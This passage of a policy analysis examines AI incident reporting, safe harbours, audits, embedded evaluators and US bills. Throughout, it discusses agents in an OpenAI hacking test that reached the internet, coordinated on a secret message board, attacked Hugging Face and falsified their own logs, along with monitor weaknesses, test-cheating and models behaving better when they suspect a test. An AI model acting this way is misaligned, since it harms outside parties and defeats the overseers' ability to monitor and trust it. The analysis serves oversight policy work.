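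| Sign | Due under a 15-day deadline | Due under a 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet (about 26 May) | 10 June | 29 May |
| Monitoring alert (27 June) | 12 July | 30 June |
| Administrator-level compromise (5 July) | 20 July | 8 July |

The intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems began on 11 July. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have brought in all three reports before then, while a 15-day deadline would have brought in only a report about the signs in May. OpenAI had already resumed its hacking evaluations by 8 July, when the third report would have been due under the shorter deadline. But an official who read the reports in order would have seen the same evaluation cause trouble twice in nine days, and would have had three days before the intrusion to ask OpenAI why it was running such tests again. This is the best argument for a short deadline, although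 it assumes that someone competent would have read the reports promptly.

One objection is that officials would receive more trivial reports than they could handle. AI agents misbehave often, and METR has found that they routinely cheat on its hardest tasks. If every attempt to cheat counted as a near miss, a company might have thousands to report each day.

A narrower definition would keep the number of reports manageable. If 15 companies each reported two near misses a week, there would be 1,560 reports a year. At four hours each, reviewing them would take officials 6,240 hours, or the work of between three and four full-time employees. If each report took ten hours to write, each company would need a little over half of one employee's time. Investigating the causes would take far more work, but a responsible company should be doing that already.

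The definition could list the events a company must report, such as a model gaining access to an outside system without permission, disabling or deceiving its monitoring, or taking control of internal infrastructure. That list would cover OpenAI's three warning signs and the German wiki.

The false tip is a borderline case, because anyone may use a public tip form. A sensible rule would have companies collect minor events like this in a quarterly log and report only serious ones promptly. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar, in which companies send a simple notice first and details later. They would also choose reportable events by how much officials could learn from them, so companies could stop reporting a type of event once everyone understood it.

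The list would also have to define what counts as a single event. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The attack should produce one report, not 700. But a company that assesses each agent's actions separately might file none if they each look harmless. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises draft EU guidance for assuming that one system causes one failure.

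**Candour.** Hospitals provide the most discouraging evidence. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospitals' own systems had captured only about 14% of the events in which Medicare patients were harmed. Staff had not thought 62% of the events needed reporting. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but didn't on that occasion.

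Classen and colleagues (2011) found an even larger gap in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*. They compared three ways of detecting harm, using the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals. Together, the methods found 393 adverse events, of which voluntary reports identified four, or about 1%. Reviewers who searched the records for signs of trouble, such as an order for an antidote, found 354.

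These studies measured whether staff reported incidents to their own hospital, which has to happen before the hospital can report them to anyone else. A reporting law for AI developers would have the same weakness, because it would also depend on staff reporting internally first. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alert on 27 June, found the cause and decided that the evaluation could continue. A duty to report near misses would have made no difference unless they had recognised the event as a near miss.

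The hospital figures are therefore a reason to write a specific list of reportable events, which would leave less to engineers' judgement, and to search for incidents instead of waiting for people to report them. Searching should be easier for AI developers than for hospitals, because agents' actions can leave detailed logs that software can search. But OpenAI's agents falsified some of their logs, so companies would also need records that agents can't edit.

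### Safe harbours

Kolt and colleagues proposed safe harbours, which would protect developers from liability when they report. US aviation already has safe harbours, and the scheme that followed the TWA crash is the usual model.

The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975 but soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. The scheme has collected more than two million reports since 1976 and has recently received roughly 100,000 a year.

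These numbers show that people will report a lot when it is safe. They don't measure what share of near misses pilots report or how many accidents the scheme has prevented. Pilots report partly to obtain the protection, so the total includes many minor events.

If a law applied the same conditions to OpenAI, the company could have received protection for the signs in May, when agents had reached the internet but, as far as anyone knew, had not harmed anyone, but not for the attack on Hugging Face, which would count as an accident. Companies would therefore have good reason to report a near miss early, before it led to an accident that the safe harbour didn't cover.

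A safe harbour weakens accountability. If it blocked lawsuits over the harm itself, Hugging Face might have had to pay for OpenAI's mistake. A narrower version would prevent officials and plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts in other ways. It could also waive the state's fines for violations that a company promptly reports. California's fines are so small that the state would give up little by waiving them, but the waiver might not persuade a large company to report anything it would prefer to hide.

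Companies might flood the regulator with vague reports to get protection for anything that later came to light. The protection should therefore cover only events that a company describes specifically, including what its staff knew and when.

A safe harbour can help when people know that something has gone wrong and are afraid to say so. It won't help when they don't realise that anything reportable has happened, which the hospital studies suggest is the more common problem. OpenAI's account of May and June is also mostly about staff who misjudged what they saw. A company would naturally prefer that explanation, but it is plausible.

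Anonymity would also be much harder to protect than in aviation, where NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. If a regulator published an anonymous report about agents that had formed a secret message board during a hacking test, engineers at rival companies could probably guess which of perhaps 15 developers was involved. Developers would therefore still risk bad publicity, which a safe harbour cannot prevent.

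GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which seems about right given this evidence. A state could offer a safe harbour for near misses alone for two years, while still requiring companies to report them. Officials could then compare what companies reported with what independent reviewers found in a sample of the companies' logs, as Classen and colleagues did with patients' records. If companies still reported only a small fraction of what the reviewers found, the safe harbour would not justify its drawbacks.

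## How outsiders can check that a report is true

Suppose Heron's developer reports to a regulator that the model has only modest hacking abilities, and this is false. The company may have omitted something it knew, such as a set of tests in which Heron did much better. It may have misstated something, for example by claiming it had switched off Heron's safeguards for a test when it had left them on. Or it may not have known about Heron's abilities, because its hacking tests were too easy or it never ran any.

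The right check depends on what is wrong with the report. If it leaves out results, an employee who saw them can reveal the omission, and so can an auditor who is allowed to read files the company did not select. An auditor can catch a misstatement by repeating some of the tests or comparing the report with the original logs. These checks don't help much when nobody at the company knows the truth. Someone then has to produce new evidence by testing the model in a way the company hadn't tried or by searching the records of what the model did.

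In a large company, information may also fail to reach the people who report to regulators. In early July, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not know about the agents' message board. If they had written a report to a regulator that week, it could have been honest and still left out the most important fact.

### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how audits of frontier developers might work. An outside auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge the company's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain work from the proposal, but they are also among the few people with experience of such assessments.

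The audits would cover four kinds of risk: people misusing a model, a model behaving in ways that nobody intended, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. With Heron, this could happen in several ways:

- The auditor examines the version on sale, while an internal version has access to far more of the company's systems.
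- The auditor approves Heron in May, and in June the company connects it to a powerful new tool.
- Heron refuses a harmful request in a chat window but completes the same task when other software breaks it into harmless-looking steps.
- The auditor checks the security of the service that customers use, while Heron's weights sit on a poorly protected server.

Auditors would examine the developer's models, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware records seem a promising way to find omissions from a report. If the developer reported three large training runs but its chips had done enough work for five, the auditors would know to ask about the difference.

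Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length | Access | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; the ability to switch some filters off; a few internal documents | Yes |
| **2. Moderate** | Months at least | Some access to the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety cases; past incidents; staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
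| **3. High** | Several years | Full access to the internal workings of all models; authority to examine any concern | Not yet |
| **4. Very high** | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet |

One proposal is for frontier developers to start with limited assurance and for the leading ones to move up to moderate assurance soon. At the moderate level, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare its written policies with what staff say happens, and check that the model they examined was the one customers were using.

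According to the paper, audits at these two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level. If an auditor approved Heron's report today, the regulator could reasonably infer that it contained few careless errors, but managers might still have hidden something.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. An auditor might conclude that Heron's safeguards are adequate as long as a person approves every training run it launches. If the company dropped the approval step, it could no longer cite that finding.

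Illinois will require a narrower check from 2028, when large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the state's requirements (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The auditor will check whether a company kept its promises. This is useful, but a company with an undemanding safety framework could pass every year. The word "retain" also suggests that the developer will hire the auditor itself.

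### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to go easy on it. The best evidence of how much this incentive matters is a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. For two years, the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 233 of 473 plants, which they chose at random. In those plants:

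- the researchers assigned the auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- a second team returned to some plants to repeat the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also took their own measurements at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

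Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the difference was not due to better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. They had good reason to worry about accurate reports because the regulator could shut them down.

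The trial changed four things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from removing the plants' choice of auditor. It would also be hard to copy exactly for frontier AI. A second team can remeasure a chimney's smoke and get a comparable number, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether Heron's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, whereas very few organisations can assess a frontier model, and most of them already work with the companies they would audit.

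Even so, a gap between 7% and 59% is large enough that legislators should not rely on auditors' professional pride. Illinois could have its regulator assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers, who must already contribute to the regulator's costs. A second auditor could repeat a sample of the tests, at least those with numerical results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and work under standard terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. They also propose a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the board that supervises the accountants of US listed companies. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and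 the Gujarat results strongly support this.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Some evaluators who might one day carry out such audits now work inside developers by invitation. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessors can examine things that are hard to send outside a company, such as its live monitoring systems, and can follow up on anything that surprises them. This makes them better suited than most auditors to find things the company doesn't know.

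Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, points out that outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The problems behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught them.

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted them to examine whether the evidence in its safety cases is sound and whether its teams follow the conditions in those cases. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published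 them.

The first agreements, with four organisations, followed in November. The table summarises terms from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
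| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

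METR can now sample versions of an OpenAI model from different points in training, along with the company's own records of misbehaviour. This goes well beyond the outside testing OpenAI described a year earlier, in November 2025, which mostly concerned early versions of models before launch. If OpenAI's monitors missed something during the training run, METR has a fair chance of finding it.

Transluce has published the most detail about its terms. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited reasoning. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

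If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. This is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because it gives directors evidence that management didn't write.

The public will get less information. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce controls the rest of its report and can disclose whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. But it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would include a model like the unreleased one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

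Apollo's terms are better in one respect, since OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. They are worse for anything Apollo learns in conversation, because it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

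### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's Slack messages, where staff might discuss problems they never put in a formal document.

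Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI would therefore learn of the contact before an unapproved employee could tell Apollo that managers had left something out of a report.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

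Ahmad's description may well be accurate, but the arrangement is not what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI cited commitments under a White House accord in its announcement and did not mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

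The restrictions could affect the results. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, and that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If so, readers should take "we found no evidence of subversion" in Apollo's reports to apply only to the records Apollo saw.

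Charnock and colleagues suggest a stronger arrangement, in which assessors would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give a reason each time it refused access. Serious concerns would go to the board and, if that failed, to a government body. This would take more of the company's staff time and increase the risk of leaks, though vetting and supervision would reduce that risk. Nuclear plants and banks already use both with on-site inspectors.

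### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic started earlier, but on a small scale. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found several weaknesses that the company had not known about, so even a fully candid report from Anthropic would have omitted them. That one person could find them in three weeks suggests that short visits are worthwhile, and perhaps that many others remained.

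Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's current agreements are pilots, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. Anthropic also redacted most of METR's key evidence in the October assessment, so outsiders face a similar difficulty at both companies. Both companies chose their assessors and can end the arrangements, so the conflict of interest in Gujarat could arise here even if the assessors are unpaid, because an evaluator who publishes harsh findings may not be invited back.

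### Employees who speak out

Employees are often the best source on what a company has left out. Suppose an engineer knows that managers removed a failed test from Heron's quarterly summary. If the engineer reports this to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem, SB 53 protects them. The protection applies only if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

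If the company fires the engineer and a court finds that the disclosure contributed to the firing, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York and Illinois also have general laws that protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

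The EU's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and they can go straight to the authorities. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the directive protects reports of lawbreaking, so someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule may have no protection.

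None of these laws clearly protects an employee who confides in an outside evaluator. That gap became important in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's own inquiry. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

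OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the breach. The company said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). It also denied firing them for warning about AI's dangers (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*).

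The three researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and adds, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email, but that it had given her access for recruiting work and did not remove it when she asked. In a joint letter, all three deny leaking concerns to the press about OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra, and deny any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR.

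Outsiders can't settle this without seeing OpenAI's evidence. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to publish the details. But an employee who acts as the contact for an outside investigation has to share confidential information. If the limits are unclear, the employee can easily overstep them, or the company can easily claim afterwards that they did. OpenAI tells staff that they may report to government agencies and offers them an anonymous line for concerns, but it distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. That distinction gives little guidance to an employee whose job is to answer METR's questions.

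The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was among the four assessors it announced in November. The limits on whom Apollo can talk to give more support to the worry about access, but nobody has shown that the dismissals led to those limits.

Whoever is right, other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs over how they handled information, but not exactly what the three did. Some will probably say less to evaluators as a result. Developers could reduce this problem by giving each contact written rules on what they may share. Legislators could add accredited auditors to the list of people employees may safely tell.

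### Models that suspect a test

Even if a company hides nothing from its auditors, the test results may be misleading. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result.

OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of tests that judge their alignment by their behaviour. The company found that o3 and later models reasoned more about being evaluated as they went through reinforcement learning, even though that training was meant to improve their abilities. In a 2025 study with OpenAI, Apollo Research tested a training method that greatly reduced covert misbehaviour, but the models also became better at recognising the tests, which made the improvement harder to interpret.

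The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models. In December 2026, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that Heron would sabotage its developer's research if it expected to get away with it. A safe Heron always passes the test. An unsafe Heron passes 20% of the time if it can't recognise the test, and 90% of the time if it can. After Heron passes, the chance that it is unsafe is:

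- **if it can't recognise the test:** (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = about 2%
- **if it can:** (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) = about 9%

In the second case the officials have learned almost nothing, although the developer ran the test properly and reported the result truthfully.

To know whether Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real work, outsiders would need to compare the 96% figure with how often the model suspects a test during real work. If that rate were also 96%, its suspicions would not help it choose when to misbehave. The 96% figure alone does not show that the model was sure it was being tested, that its suspicions changed its behavior, or that it is dangerous.

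Evaluation awareness also affects some results more than others. If Heron breaks into a well-defended network during a test, it has the ability to do so whether or not it suspected it was being tested, but if it fails, it may have held back on purpose. So regulators can still trust most reports that a model has a dangerous ability, but should be more cautious about reports that it lacks one or that it behaves well.

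Assessors can get around part of the problem by looking at what models do outside tests. Apollo's pilot includes checking whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert controls during internal use, and METR can compare versions from different stages of training. Goodfire's research on models' internals may eventually reveal intentions that their behaviour doesn't. But a model that expects to be monitored during ordinary use may behave well there too, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own logs.

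Developers could at least report, alongside the results, how often a model suspected it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues include this measure, called evaluation awareness, among the scores that companies should disclose in their proposals on internal models. Officials would have reason to put little weight on good behaviour if the figure were high, but a low figure would be harder to interpret, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in the reasoning that evaluators read.

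## What should happen after a report: notice, waiting periods and the power to stop

Even a complete and accurate report does not slow a developer down unless the law attaches a consequence to it. Suppose Heron's developer tells a regulator on 1 March that Heron has crossed the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The company plans to start using Heron for its own research on 8 March and to put it on sale on 1 April. The table shows what would happen under four kinds of law.

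| Design | What the regulator can do | When the company can use and sell Heron | If the regulator never responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Read the report and warn others | 8 March and 1 April | The dates stand |
| **Questions and publication** | Demand answers and publish what it learns | 8 March and 1 April, unless publicity persuades the company to wait | The dates stand |
| **Waiting period of 60 days** | Study Heron before anyone uses it | 30 April for both | The company goes ahead on 30 April |
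| **Approval** | Refuse, or set conditions | When the regulator agrees | The company can never use or sell Heron |

The designs differ most when the regulator is slow. Under an approval law, a backlog would keep even a safe model off the market.

Publication can have some effect even if the regulator has no power to stop the company. If the regulator publishes a critical summary on 25 March, hospitals can prepare, and large customers may refuse to buy Heron until the company fixes the problem. But customers have less influence over the company's internal use of Heron, and a detailed summary could tell criminals what the model can do.

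A waiting period gives officials time, but when it ends they may only be able to ask the company to hold the model back. Legislators can therefore also let officials issue a stop order if they can show that the model is dangerous enough. An approval law instead requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough. Evidence about a new model is often ambiguous, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof.

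### Moran's incident reporting bill

None of the federal bills described here had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bills that haven't passed by that date will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require little more than notice. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a reportable event. If a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the department would have 48 hours to inform four congressional leaders and six committee chairs.

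The bill covers dangerous abilities as well as incidents, so Heron's developer would have to report the crossed threshold within a week of discovering it. It also covers near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. The Commerce Department would choose which models the bill covers, giving particular weight to their abilities.

However, the bill bars federal, state and local governments from using the reports to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Officials could still use a report to respond to a threat, for example by warning hospitals about Heron, but the bill gives them no power to delay or halt the model. Moran wants the government to have "the information needed to act quickly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), but his bill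 mostly leaves open what officials would do next.

The restriction is a strong form of safe harbour and might make companies more candid. But if an agency learned of a serious hazard from a report, it would need to find other evidence before it could regulate the company.

The bill leaves state AI safety laws in place. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

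### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader plan, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would block state AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers would publish a safety report before releasing a frontier model and undergo audits by government-licensed organisations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry objections to the "aggressive auditing regime", while a safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little.

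On 23 July the two representatives introduced one part of the draft as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Like the state laws, it would require safety frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Unlike the state laws, the bill would count a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so an event like the Hugging Face breach would probably qualify if it involved a frontier model.

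But crossing a capability threshold is not an incident, so Heron's developer might not report it until its next quarterly summary. A faster warning would have to come from a verifier. The bill requires the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier judges whether the company's safeguards are adequate and reports to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months. If a new ability invalidates its last assessment, the verifier has seven days to report again.

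A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use. Suppose the verifier reaches this conclusion about Heron on 10 March:

- **By 13 March**, it refers the matter to the Secretary.
- **On 14 March**, the Secretary issues a provisional order to stop using Heron.
- **By 24 March**, the company can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order.
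- **By 23 April**, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide.
- **On 28 April**, the provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings.

A company that defied an order to stop could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and people who wilfully defied it could go to prison. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover later models trained largely on Heron's outputs, so the company could not avoid it by distilling Heron into a new model.

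This is an emergency power, though, and the Secretary can use it only after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk, a term the bill defines almost as narrowly as the state laws do. The company could argue that Heron's filters keep the risk well below that level. The company would also have been using Heron internally for six days before the order arrived, because the bill has no waiting period.

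Two other features weaken the bill:

- **The computing threshold can only rise.** The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Officials may increase that number but not reduce it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, so the Secretary could not use this power to stop some of the most capable models on sale.
- **The developer hires its verifier.** The pollution audits in Gujarat show the danger of this. The bill does require conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly government study of the verifiers' independence. A verifier can also lose its licence if it approves a model whose safeguards prove inadequate. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes.

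Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That flexibility helps when tests go out of date within months, but it makes the verifiers' quality even more important.

The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing new obligations for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue over violations. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, argues in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that uniform standards are better than fifty different sets of rules.

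The bill could leave a gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones. It sets no later start date for its limits on state law, so they would presumably apply at once, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework and arrange their first audit. Khan (2026) warned of this danger in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, comments for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, on a similar plan from OpenAI. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

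The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face breach, new language on containing models. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

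Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill comes closer to requiring approval before release, because it would ban developers from releasing a model unless they comply with a federal testing programme. The Energy Department would have 90 days to launch the programme, according to Biometric Update. A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would create an AI risk board within NIST and define frontier models by how well they perform dangerous tasks, which would avoid the problem with the computing threshold.

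### Voluntary access and improvised limits

President Trump's June 2026 order is weaker than any of these bills because it only invites developers to share new models early. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered a stronger review after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe", but the final order does not require this.

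Most leading developers have agreed to some government testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates frontier models. In November, OpenAI cited commitments under a White House accord when it announced its embedded assessors.

The government has still restricted models when it was worried enough. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Later that month it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls these episodes "improvised regulation".

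So if officials have no formal power to stop a release, they may still restrict it using powers designed for something else, without a published standard, a hearing or an expiry date. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds, such as trade policy.

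### An evaluator that cannot block a release

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan argues that "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission inverts the usual precautionary logic". In Khan's view, this requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI's staff could keep up, so developers would face the least scrutiny when the agency was busiest.

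A rough calculation shows how staffing limits the number of models CAISI can evaluate. Suppose five developers each submit a model every two months, and each evaluation takes eight specialists six weeks. That makes 30 evaluations and 1,440 specialist-weeks of work a year, which would require 32 specialists working 45 weeks each. If CAISI had only 16, it would finish half the evaluations, and the other 15 models would go on sale without one. If developers then released models twice as often, CAISI would finish only a quarter of the evaluations.

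Hiring specialists and measuring risks may be bigger obstacles than money. Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act draft implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. At $600,000 each, including overheads, 32 specialists would cost about $19 million. But the agency would compete for them with the companies it evaluates. Khan points out that special hiring rules can speed up government recruitment but do not close the pay gap. More staff also wouldn't solve the lack of agreed methods for measuring some of the most serious risks, such as losing control of a model.

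Under OpenAI's plan, developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they responded, and they would remain liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this could work for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit afterwards can't undo one. There is also a reasonable case against letting a single agency veto a release, since the agency might be too cautious or give in to political pressure.

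As a compromise, Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. If CAISI hadn't finished reviewing Heron after 60 days, it might get another 30. This would stop a short backlog from defeating the rule, but it wouldn't help a permanently understaffed agency.

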